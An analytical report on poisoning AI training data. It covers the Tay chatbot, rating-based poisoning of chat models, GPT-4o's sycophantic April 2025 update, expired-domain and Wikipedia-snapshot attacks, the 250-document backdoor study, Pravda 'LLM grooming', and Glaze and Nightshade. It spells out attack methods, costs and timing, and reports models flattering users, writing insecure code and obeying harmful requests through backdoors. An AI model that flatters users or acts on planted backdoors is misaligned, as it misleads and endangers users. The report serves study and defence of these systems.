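Tay also posted tweets that nobody had dictated, and these are harder to explain. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". When another asked whether the Holocaust happened, it answered "It was made up", according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*. Within 15 hours it had called feminism a "cult" and written "i love feminism now".

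An IEEE Spectrum article archived by the AI Incident Database gives the Gervais reply as an example of Tay having internalised the trolls' language. Thomas thought it was an ordinary text-generation mistake, in which Tay had linked Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism from a large body of text and attached them to the wrong person. His explanation is at least as plausible, because Microsoft had built Tay from public data and material by comedians, and the association could easily have been there before any trolls talked to it. Tay's contradictory remarks about feminism don't settle the question, since a bot could make them whether it learned from all its users or from none.

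Better evidence would be a phrase that one user taught Tay and that Tay later repeated to a stranger. Thomas first claimed that this had happened and that dictated text had entered Tay's language system, but he withdrew the claim after searching for examples and finding none. Microsoft was deleting tweets, so his search doesn't rule out that such examples existed, but people who say Tay learned its racism still need to produce one.

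Thomas also quotes a developer whose own chatbot "went casually racist" a day or two after he switched it on. The developer used the logs to trace the change to one particularly vitriolic user. Months later the bot still occasionally made a racist remark. This account is an unverified comment from an internet forum, and the user may not have intended to corrupt the bot. Even so, Microsoft has published no similar evidence connecting one person's messages to Tay's later behaviour.

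Hershkovitz notes that Microsoft said nothing about the flaw, but still presents Tay as a real-world case of poisoning and writes that the attackers used its real-time learning. Microsoft's account supports a narrower claim, that a group of users deliberately abused a live chatbot and made it publish their words under the company's name. It is unknown whether they also changed the model.

### How a thumbs-up changes a model

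Telling a current chatbot what to say usually achieves little, because only the person who typed the request sees the answer. The more serious possibility is that companies train later versions on how users interact with them. ChatGPT shows thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons with its answers, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* confirms that the company uses these ratings to shape its models' behaviour.

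OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process. The company starts with a model trained on a large amount of text and fine-tunes it on examples of ideal answers. It then gives the model prompts, scores its answers, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. User ratings can supply one of these signals. The training happens in batches, and OpenAI made five major updates to its GPT-4o model in about a year, so a false rating has no effect until the next update that uses it.

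OpenAI does not publish the formula it uses to turn ratings into changes in the weights. One published method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), works directly from single ratings and tries to make this quantity small:

loss = 1 − σ(f · β · [r − z]), where r = log(new probability of the answer / old probability)

Here f is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, β is a constant, z measures how far the model as a whole has drifted from its starting point, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Before training, r and z are both 0 and the loss is 0.5. Suppose β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of one answer while z stays near 0. The loss falls to about 0.48 if the user liked the answer and rises to about 0.52 if the user disliked it. The program therefore raises the answer's probability after a thumbs-up and lowers it after a thumbs-down, whether or not the answer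 is true.

### Teaching a model about the wag

Spammers write their own spam and then vote on it, but a chatbot user who wants to exploit this can only rate what the model writes. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) got round this by telling the model to flip a coin and reply with one of two sentences. The first said that the "wag", an animal they had invented, lives in the African jungle, and the second denied that it was a recognised species. The simulated attacker gave a thumbs-up when the model replied with the first sentence, which was false.

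The coin flip makes the model produce the false sentence only some of the time. If the model never produced it, there would be nothing to reward, and if it always did, training could hardly make it more likely. The trick is similar to "repeat after me", but with a rating that can train the next version of the model to produce the dictated words.

The researchers tried the prompts on GPT-5, which gave the false sentence 43% of the time, but they trained only small open models, using Zephyr-7B-beta for the main experiments. They simulated the ratings rather than collecting them from a live service. A typical training set had 2,000 rated examples, 200 from the attacker and the rest from a public dataset of ordinary preferences. After training, they removed the coin-flip instruction and tested the model with plain questions.

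| What the attacker promoted | Test | Attacker's examples | Poisoned answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wag exists | Two choices | 200 of 2,000 | 51% |
| The wag exists, with "What is a wag?" added to the attack prompt | Two choices | 200 of 2,000 | 65% |
| False financial news | Two choices | 200 of 2,000 | 81% |
| Insecure code | Open request | 200 of 2,000 | 60% |
| False facts | Open question | 5,000 of 10,000 | 16% |

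Before the attack, the model chose the false statement about the wag 5% of the time and the false news 34% of the time. The increases are large, but random choice between two statements would be wrong half the time, so a rate of 51% means the model no longer favors the true statement but doesn't favor the false one either.

The attack on facts nearly failed on open questions, which are what most people ask chatbots. When the training set had up to 5,000 examples and the attacker supplied as many as 40% of them, the model reverted to its earlier knowledge. It repeated the falsehoods only when half of 10,000 examples were false, and then in 16% of its answers. An ordinary user is unlikely to be able to supply half of a company's ratings.

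The code result is more worrying. The attacker rewarded programs that switch off the check on a website's security certificate, which lets an eavesdropper intercept the connection. With only 200 poisoned examples, the model switched off the check in 60% of its answers to open programming requests. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model favour something it can already do is easier than making it accept a new fact. Scores on a general knowledge test stayed about the same, so the test would not reveal the change.

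They also argue that, unlike in the simple spam filter, the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the total. In the news experiment, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones still led the model to choose the false headline 73% of the time. They attribute this to the poisoned examples all pushing the model in one direction, while ratings of unrelated answers barely counteract them. That makes sense for an imaginary animal, but many users ask about the stock market, and their ratings of correct answers would directly counteract the false news. A popular chatbot also presumably receives far more than 10,000 ratings, and the experiment can't show that 100 false ones would still matter among millions.

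The training method matters too. The effect was much weaker when the researchers repeated the wag experiment with Direct Preference Optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, although they call the effects comparable. They report 11% for the two-choice test and 5% for open questions, compared with 51% to 65% in the original experiment. Their wording leaves it unclear whether the 11% is the final rate or the increase, but it is far lower either way.

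A real company might also stop the attack before training. Two hundred prompts that begin with a coin flip and end with the same claim would be easy to find if the company checked, although the attack worked about as well in some tests where the researchers varied the wording. They acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not test.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

User ratings may already have helped make a major chatbot worse without an attacker. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

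The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the ratings probably increased flattery further because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It also suspects that changes to the model's memory of past conversations and its use of fresher data contributed. OpenAI has not published a comparison of the update with and without the ratings, so it is uncertain how much the ratings mattered.

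The tests before release missed the problem. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users and judged the results partly by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the test had the same weakness as the training. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company released it because the trial users seemed to like it. If an attacker corrupted the ratings used in both training and testing, the tests could miss the attack for the same reason.

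The episode shows that user ratings feed into the training of a widely used model and can plausibly shift its behaviour. It is much weaker evidence that a few people could do this on purpose. The bias came from a large number of honest users who liked being agreed with, and it affected the model's general manner. Someone using 200 ratings to plant a claim about the stock market would not have so many other users rating the same way.

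Recent surveys of poisoning include no confirmed case of a deliberate rating attack on a deployed language model. Tay is the only one of Hershkovitz's four main examples in which users corrupted a chatbot by talking to it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue in *AI Integrity* that such attacks are already happening, but their example is text that a researcher planted in public code repositories. Outsiders would struggle to find a rating attack because they can't see who rated what. Google could report the false votes against Gmail's filter because it had the records, but OpenAI does not mention any search for coordinated raters in its account of the April update.

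## Text planted on the web for language models to learn

Developers train language models on text copied from a huge number of websites, so anyone who publishes a page has some chance of influencing a future model. Getting the page into the training set is hard, because an outsider usually can't tell which pages a developer will collect, or when. Most research on poisoning had assumed that the attacker already controlled part of the data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found two ways to gain that control.

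### Buying expired domains

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses, each with a caption. The maintainers don't distribute the pictures because copying them would be expensive and could breach copyright or privacy. Anyone who wants to train on such a dataset downloads the pictures from the original websites.

The list stays the same when the websites on it change. If a domain's owner stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and put a different picture at the old address. Anyone who later downloads the dataset gets the new picture with the old caption. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer saw a different picture from the one later users get.

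At 2023 prices, an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 408 million images, for no more than $60 a year. COYO-700M was exposed even when it was new. It took nearly a year to collect, and by its release in August 2022, domains holding 0.1% of its images had already expired. An attacker could have bought them all for less than $1,000.

To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests for six months. They served no pictures, but counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned.

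They then simulated the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. They chose image addresses whose captions already contained a useful word, such as "apple", because an attacker can't edit the captions. They replaced the pictures at 1,000 of those addresses with a single unrelated picture. A model trained on the altered dataset labelled the unrelated picture as the chosen object for six of the ten objects they tried. A similar attack made a safety filter reject nine of ten harmless pictures as unsafe. Each target required altering only 0.00025% of the dataset.

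The researchers also looked for signs that anyone had already carried out this attack. In one older dataset, they found a single domain that had changed hands and now served different images, but its new owner was only showing adverts. They checked a few thousand domains in LAION-400M and found nothing malicious. As of 2023, they knew of no real attack on a dataset of this size.

### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

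The second method works on text. Wikipedia forbids developers from crawling its live site and instead gives them a copy of the whole encyclopedia, which it makes twice a month. An edit that is present when the copying program reaches the article stays in that copy permanently, even if a volunteer reverts it a minute later. Volunteers revert most vandalism within minutes, so an edit made at a random time will probably be gone before the program copies the article.

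The program goes through the articles in a fixed order and at a steady speed, so an attacker can predict when it will reach a particular one:

t ≈ t₀ + (t′ − t′₀)

Here t₀ is when the current copy began, t′₀ is when the previous one began, and t′ is when the program reached the article last time. If the program took five hours to reach the article last time, it will take about five hours again. These predictions were mostly accurate to within 30 minutes.

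An edit must be made before the program copies the page, but if it is made too early, it may be undone before then. Carlini and colleagues used 18 months of edit records to calculate the best time to make an edit, without making any themselves. They estimated that at least 6.5% of well-timed edits to the English Wikipedia would get into the copy.

The 6.5% figure is more useful as the chance that one edit succeeds, roughly one in 15. The paper also describes it as the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could poison, which is misleading because Wikipedia would block anyone who tried to edit that many articles. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and the figure for the most exposed edition was 25.3%.

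Both methods have fairly simple remedies. A maintainer can publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that stops matching if the file changes in any way, and the maintainers of six of the datasets now do so. But honest websites also resize and re-encode their pictures, which breaks the match. Of the 2.9 million images still online from one 2018 dataset, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a developer who required a match would discard most of the usable data. Wikipedia could hold each copy for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. A one-day hold would catch about 90% of the edits that editors eventually revert, compared with 50% for a five-minute hold.

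Neither remedy helps much with Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, because pages change for many legitimate reasons and no trusted editor checks them.

### The 250-document experiment

Planting a few pages in a training set would be pointless if a model needed millions of them to learn anything. Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model is an enormous amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. It was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

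The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). Larger models normally train on more text, so the researchers used about 20 tokens per parameter for each size, a token being a word or a piece of one. They also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (a fixed string of characters) and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger but write normally otherwise.

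They measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which shows how unpredictable a piece of text is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token given the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. The researchers counted the attack as successful if adding the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size.

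The table shows how much this changes the attacker's task. It uses the poisoned documents' average length of 1,680 tokens.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

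A likely reason is that the trigger appears nowhere else, so no amount of ordinary text teaches the model to follow it with anything other than gibberish. The rare words in the SpamBayes attack were vulnerable for much the same reason. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean text.

They got similar results with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and with one that made a fine-tuned model obey harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. In the second case, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than whether there were 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones. But that attack requires access to the fine-tuning data, which often comes from contractors, so someone who can only publish web pages couldn't carry it out this way.

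The researchers chose gibberish for the experiment because they could measure it straight after the first stage of training. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later stages that turn a raw model into a chatbot, and they say they have not demonstrated a complete attack. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Anthropic says the finding applies to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects.

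The researchers also put the documents into the training set themselves. As The Decoder points out, a real attacker would first have to get them there. At the success rate estimated for Wikipedia, making 250 successful edits would take about 3,850 attempts, and a paragraph of random tokens is easy to spot. Publishing 250 ordinary web pages is much easier, but a developer's quality filter would probably remove gibberish before training. Documents for a backdoor that produced fluent text would be harder to filter out, but the attacker might need more of them.

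### Medical misinformation in The Pile

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and Alyakin inserted false claims about some medical topics into The Pile, a public dataset that developers use to train language models. They left other topics alone for comparison. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens produced models that were more likely to make harmful medical errors. This happened even though the training set already contains accurate text about most diseases and drugs, which ought to make ​poisoning a model's medical knowledge harder than teaching it a meaningless trigger.

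Though small, that share is about six times what 250 documents made up in the training data of the previous experiment's largest model. The attack also has no trigger, so any patient who asked about an affected topic could get a bad answer.

Most of The Pile's medical content comes from PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers and abstracts that outsiders can't easily alter. According to a summary by Amplyfi, a market-intelligence company, 27.4% of the medical concepts come from more vulnerable sources such as Common Crawl, and an attack could cost less than $1,000. Amplyfi also reports that the usual medical tests for language models failed to detect the poisoning.

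Alber and colleagues proposed checking a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of accepted relationships such as which drug treats which disease. Amplyfi says that this caught over 90% of the misinformation, with an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines the share of bad passages caught (R) with the share of flagged passages that really were bad (P):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If recall is at least 0.9, precision is at most about 0.82, so at least nearly one in five flagged passages was a false alarm. That may be tolerable if a doctor reviews the warnings, but it would annoy people using a chatbot on their own.

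The researchers ran this demonstration on their own copy of the data, so it doesn't show whether anyone has planted medical falsehoods for models to learn.

### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected campaign outside the laboratory involves the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites unrelated to the Russian newspaper of the same name. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. They do no original reporting. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, estimated that the network publishes more than 10,000 articles a day. That estimate was probably too low because the sample left out some of the most active sites, according to The Daily Declaration (2025), an Australian opinion site.

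The American Sunlight Project suspected that the network was publishing text for software to read. It called the tactic "LLM grooming", an attempt to make language models more likely to repeat a certain narrative. The evidence about motive is indirect. *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists by the people who coined the term, refers only to a "potential intent" to influence chatbots.

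NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, also reported that John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff turned propagandist, told Russian officials in a Moscow speech that pushing Russian narratives could change AI worldwide. The speech is good evidence that people in Moscow had the idea. But Dougan is known for a different network, of fake local news sites, so his speech is weak evidence of what Pravda's operators were trying to do.

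NewsGuard tested the theory in March 2025 by auditing ten leading chatbots on 15 falsehoods that Pravda sites had spread. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods 33% of the time, and seven cited Pravda articles as sources (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*).

The 33% is hard to interpret without knowing how often chatbots agree with false claims in general. In a similar NewsGuard audit from June 2024, *Top 10 generative AI models mimic Russian disinformation claims* (Sadeghi, 2024), chatbots also repeated stories from Dougan's network about a third of the time. Perhaps both networks were equally successful, but the rate may also depend heavily on how NewsGuard words its questions. Asking chatbots about invented claims that no website had published would help to separate these explanations.

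### The reply from Manchester and Bern

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School *Misinformation Review*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) got much lower numbers than NewsGuard. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts or its scoring rules, using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and counting some answers even though they had flagged the claim as disinformation.

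On 22 April 2025, researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four of those 34 used the Pravda link to support a falsehood. About a third of the other 30 presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives it more credit than it deserves.

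The researchers think the citations come from data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. Their three general questions, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, never led to a Pravda citation. All 34 citations came from narrower questions, 20 of them from questions based on very specific Pravda stories, such as a claim that the Pentagon supervises 13 biological laboratories in Armenia. Reputable news organisations rarely debunk such detailed claims, so a chatbot that searches for one may find only the sites that made it up.

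This is a good explanation of why those answers cited Pravda, but it doesn't rule out grooming, which depends on the publisher's intent. A propagandist could deliberately publish in a data void, where few other sources are available. Alyukov and colleagues consider this unlikely here, because the network copies pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media cover the subject. That is reasonable, though bulk copying would fill many voids without anyone having to look for them.

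Many of the study's 416 answers are also repeats of the same 13 questions, so they provide less evidence than answers to 416 different questions would. The researchers call the study preliminary and warn against generalising from it. The gap between 33% and 5% doesn't show that chatbots improved between March and April, because the audits used different questions, chatbots and scoring.

A later, even smaller test supports the same conclusion. A November 2025 article from the Australian university UTS (2025) described retrying some of NewsGuard's prompts and finding no Pravda sources. ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the false stories and linked to fact-checkers. The article calls the test anecdotal.

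### Learned in training or found by search

A chatbot may repeat a Pravda story because the story was in its training data and affected its weights, or because the chatbot searched the web when the user asked, found a Pravda page, and summarised it. Only the first is model poisoning as defined here. In the second case the weights don't change, and the falsehood disappears from the chatbot's answers once the search engine stops returning the page.

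Most of the evidence concerns web search. A working link to a Pravda article suggests that the chatbot had just found it by searching, especially since Alyukov and colleagues saw no invented web addresses. Their prompts also asked for a list of sources with specific links, which encourages a chatbot to search. Copilot produced 28 of the 34 citations and Grok produced the other six, while ChatGPT and Gemini produced none. Differences in the companies' search systems or in the sites they block could easily explain this variation.

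The false answers are more ambiguous. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 but never cited a Pravda site. It might have learned the claims in training, guessed, accepted the question's premise, or read a page it didn't cite. Its answers to the same question disagreed 17% of the time, compared with 3–4% for the other chatbots. This inconsistency suggests guessing more than firmly learned falsehoods, though weakly learned ones could produce the same pattern.

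News reports often missed the distinction between search and training. Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the network was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", which suggests search. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* restated this as saying that the content goes into the training data of major chatbots. It also says the chatbots repeated at least 207 false claims, which can't be right because the audit tested only 15. The larger number probably refers to all the false claims the websites had published.

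A better test would be to turn off web search and ask the same questions of two versions of a model, one trained before the articles appeared and one trained after. If only the newer version repeated the claims, training would be the likely cause. Outsiders could run this test on their own computers for a model with public weights. A developer could also search its training data for Pravda pages and retrain a small model without them.

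Some Pravda text has quite possibly reached training sets, given how much of it there is. EUvsDisinfo, an EU project that tracks Russian disinformation, reports that Wikipedia, a standard source of training data, has quoted sources in the network. But the presence of this text in training data would not show that it had affected a model. The network publishes an average of more than 250 articles an hour, but the 250-document experiment doesn't show that this is enough, because it used a trigger that nothing else in the data contradicted. Pravda's claims about the war in Ukraine have to compete with a huge amount of other reporting, and a developer who removes duplicates would discard many copies of the network's articles.

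If the network ever poisons a model, the effect would probably appear first in obscure claims, such as the story about the Armenian laboratories, because fewer other pages cover them.

### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, a project that began in January 2026, has the stated aim of damaging AI models. It supplies a practically endless stream of corrupted training data and asks website owners to link to it, so that AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, will follow the links and collect the data. Futurism reports that the project's members work for major US AI companies, but the claim comes from one anonymous source who spoke to The Register, a technology news site. Even if it is true, the campaign relies on web-data access, and any website owner can join.

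Poison Fountain is an attack by this report's definition because its aim is to cause harm. A website owner who joins to punish crawlers for ignoring requests to stay away might call it protection, as artists do when they poison their own images.

The project claims that small quantities of its data can significantly damage a language model. Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, a copy of The Register's report, traces the idea to the 250-document experiment and says that work showed that a few malicious documents can "degrade model quality". This misreads the result, because the poisoned models still wrote normally without the trigger, and in the fine-tuning experiments they did about as well on standard tests as unpoisoned ones. The experiment shows that a small number of documents that all teach the same unusual behavior can plant a narrow backdoor. It is not evidence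 that a small amount of varied bad data would make a model worse in general.

Other research suggests that it is hard to damage a model's general performance. Carlini and colleagues note that large models tolerate a lot of random error in their training data, which can even improve their performance on unfamiliar inputs. Poison Fountain would probably need to supply a substantial share of a model's training data. A company could also block the links once it recognised them, though new copies on other websites would be harder to find. To measure the effect, someone would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the fountain's data and one without, and compare them. A crawler's visit to the links shows only that it downloaded the data, which the company may still filter out before training.

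## Artists who poison their own images: Glaze and Nightshade

Like the people behind the Pravda network, artists who post pictures online have web-data access. Since 2023, a group at the University of Chicago has offered artists two programs that alter a picture before it goes online. Glaze is meant to stop people from copying one artist's style. Nightshade is meant to corrupt what a model learns about a whole subject, such as dogs.

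### Why artists alter their pictures

An image generator such as Stable Diffusion learns from captioned pictures. Someone who wants to imitate a particular artist can download the general model and fine-tune it on that artist's work. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) reports that this takes as few as 20 pictures and less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. It also describes a Reddit user who copied the style of the American artist Hollie Mengert this way and released the model publicly.

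Keeping pictures offline would prevent this, but artists find customers by showing their work. In the researchers' survey of more than 1,000 artists, over 95% posted art online. Of those, 53% had already posted less or removed some of their art, or expected to, and many thought this would hurt their careers. Lawsuits can take years, and a ruling in one country is hard to enforce in another. Altering the pictures lets artists keep showing them in the meantime.

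### How Glaze hides a style

Shan had earlier helped create Fawkes, the program for photographs of faces. When the Chicago group tried Fawkes and LowKey on art, both did poorly, even when the changes to the images were highly visible. A face-recognition system mostly represents who is in a picture, but an image generator also has to represent objects, positions and colours. The older tools alter all of these at once, so little of the change affects style.

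Glaze first uses a style-transfer model to make a second version of the picture with the same content in a different style, such as an oil painting by Van Gogh. It then looks for a small change d to the original x that solves this problem:

minimise distance(F(x + d), F(S(x))), subject to visible difference(d) < p

F is an image encoder, the part of the generator that turns a picture into a list of numbers describing its features. S(x) is the restyled version, and p limits how much the picture may visibly change. Because x and S(x) show the same scene, their features differ mostly in style, so Glaze uses the permitted change mostly to alter style. A model fine-tuned on the altered pictures associates the artist's name with a style between the two.

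Ben Zhao, who leads the project with Heather Zheng, uses the example in his talks of a model fed altered copies of the concept artist Karla Ortiz's pictures. According to University of Chicago Magazine, the model produced an abstract swirl a little like a Van Gogh instead of her realistic figures.

Shan and colleagues asked artists to compare such imitations with the originals and rate how well the protection had worked. For Stable Diffusion imitations of four living artists, raters judged the protection successful 94.3% of the time with Glaze, against 4.6% without. The figure was 87.2% when an artist had altered only a quarter of their online pictures. The raters may have been generous, since 88% of the artists surveyed wanted to use the tool, but an automated classifier also placed 96.4% of the imitations in a different genre from the artist's own.

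### How Nightshade replaces a concept

Glaze matters only to someone fine-tuning a model on a particular artist's work. A company training a general model on billions of pictures would probably not notice it. Nightshade (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) is aimed at that kind of company.

1. The user picks a concept to corrupt, such as "dog", and a decoy, such as "cat".
2. The user takes ordinary pictures of dogs whose captions clearly describe dogs.
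3. An image generator makes a typical picture of a cat to serve as the decoy image.
4. For each dog picture x, the program finds a small change d that minimises the distance between F(x + d) and F(decoy image), again with a limit on the visible difference.
5. The user posts the altered pictures with their original captions.

The altered picture still looks like a dog and its caption says "dog", so a human checker would find nothing wrong. But in generators of this type, an encoder first compresses each picture, and the rest of the model learns from the compressed version. If the encoder represents the altered dog much as it represents a cat, the model learns to draw something catlike when a user asks for a dog.

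DailyAI notes that Nightshade works better when the concept's name appears in the image's caption, its alt text (the description attached to it on a web page) or the words nearby. Unlike the buyers of expired domains, artists control all of this text on their own websites.

A model poisoned with Nightshade misbehaves when it is given an ordinary word such as "dog". Users type such words all the time, so the damage should soon become obvious. Because Nightshade has no hidden trigger, it is a training-only attack in Goldblum and colleagues' terms, not a backdoor.

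### Why a hundred pictures can be enough

Earlier poisoning attacks typically needed close to 20% of the training set. For a model trained on a billion clean pictures, an attacker would have to add 250 million. But the Nightshade researchers observed that a typical concept has only thousands of training images. If k is the number of poisoned pictures and c the number of clean ones for the same concept, the poisoned share is

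k / (c + k)

If a training set contains 5,000 clean pictures of a concept, 1,250 poisoned ones are enough to make up 20% of the pictures of that concept. The other billion pictures in the set hardly affect the attack, because the model learns other concepts from them.

Nightshade reduces the number further by increasing the effect of each picture. Real photographs of dogs vary in breed, pose and background, so they move the model's weights in somewhat different directions. The decoy images resemble one another, so the poisoned pictures all move the weights in the same direction, as the false ratings did in the experiments by Hillel and colleagues.

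The researchers trained one model from scratch and continued the training of three existing open models, including SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, on a mixture of clean and poisoned pictures. Fewer than 100 poisoned pictures could control what SDXL drew for a chosen prompt. With about 100, an automated check found the decoy in more than 80% of the images it drew for that prompt.

The damage also spread to related concepts. A model poisoned on "dog" also produced faulty images for "puppy", "husky" and "wolf", while distant concepts were almost unaffected. This makes it harder for a developer to protect a model by blocking a single word. When the researchers attacked 250 different prompts in SDXL at once, the model could no longer produce meaningful images, even for prompts that nobody had targeted.

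These results are strong for such small numbers, but continuing to train an existing model on a modest set of new pictures is easier to disrupt than training on a billion. A full training set would contain far more clean pictures of a common subject such as dogs. Rare concepts, such as an unusual animal or a minor art movement, are probably the most vulnerable.

Nightshade also can't affect a model that has already finished training. In The Markup's *Meet Nightshade* (2023), Shan confirmed that it works only if somebody later collects the altered picture. A company that noticed its model getting one concept wrong could return to an earlier version of the model, or to pictures it collected before the tool existed.

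### Protection for whom?

Glaze benefits the artist who uses it. Nightshade does much less for the individual, because altering a picture to corrupt what a model generates for "dog" does not conceal the artist's style. It helps artists only if enough of them use it to make licensing pictures cheaper for companies than taking them without permission. An artist who left this work to others would gain just as much.

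Some people have compared Nightshade to a cyberattack. According to DailyAI, the team replied that it wants to raise the cost of training on unlicensed pictures so that licensing becomes more attractive, and that it does not aim to break models. These aims are a little hard to separate, since the cost comes from the threat of a broken model. "Protective use" is still a reasonable label for artists who alter their own pictures, because developers who leave those pictures alone are not harmed. The label would not fit someone who altered pictures and then sold them to a company as clean training data.

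### Millions of downloads

Artists took up both tools quickly. Nightshade came out in January 2024, and the Chicago team counted 250,000 downloads in its first five days. VentureBeat reported that the team had to add mirror links to handle the demand. Zhao said Glaze had 2.2 million downloads around the same time, and later said it had reached five million in its first 21 months. University of Chicago Magazine subsequently reported almost seven million.

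The only download total for Nightshade alone comes from a weaker source, DevX's *University of Chicago lab protects artists*, which gives more than 1.6 million for Nightshade and over six million for Glaze. The Nightshade figure is plausible because the website for LightShed, a research project that attacks both tools, cites a combined total of 8.8 million in 2025.

Download counts are a better measure of interest than of poisoning, because one artist may download several versions and another may install the program and never run it. Even a complete count of altered pictures would leave out how many had reached a training set and how they were divided among concepts. A million poisoned pictures spread over 100,000 concepts would average ten per concept, far below the number used in the experiments.

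### Removing Glaze with an upscaler

Someone who wants to imitate an artist can first try to remove Glaze's changes from the pictures. IMPRESS, the first method designed for this, came out in 2023. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran its code and reported several limitations, including that it worked poorly on artists who were not already famous. They also objected that the evaluation of IMPRESS relied on automated scores.

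A more damaging challenge came from Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. They tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, but not Nightshade. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected pictures by each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary. For each artist they generated images from ten prompts and showed them to paid online workers beside imitations made from unprotected art. Five workers judged each pair, and the success rate was the share of judgments that favoured the imitation of protected art:

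success rate = judgments favouring the protected version / (10 × 5)

A rate of 50% means the protection made no visible difference to the imitation, and a rate near 0% means the protection worked very well.

Glaze did worse than expected even before anyone tried to defeat it. With a standard fine-tuning program, imitations of protected art won 30% of the comparisons. Hönig and colleagues calculated from the Glaze group's own results that the figure should be at most 10%. In those results, imitations succeeded 6% of the time with protection and failed 4% of the time without it, and the protected version could win only in those cases if people never prefer a failed imitation to a successful one. Hönig and colleagues traced the gap to small differences between the two fine-tuning programs, and artists can't control which program an imitator uses.

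In noisy upscaling, their best cleaning method, the imitator adds random noise to the picture and then runs it through an upscaler, a model that produces a sharper and larger version. The Glaze group had tried compressing the picture as a JPEG before upscaling it, and reported that the protection survived. The upscaler was trained on pictures with added noise, so it removes noise well but magnifies the marks left by compression. Replacing the compression with noise raised the median success rate against Glaze to 40%.

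Noisy upscaling also avoids the objection to IMPRESS about little-known artists. It succeeded 43.5% of the time for the contemporary artists and 42.2% for the historical ones.

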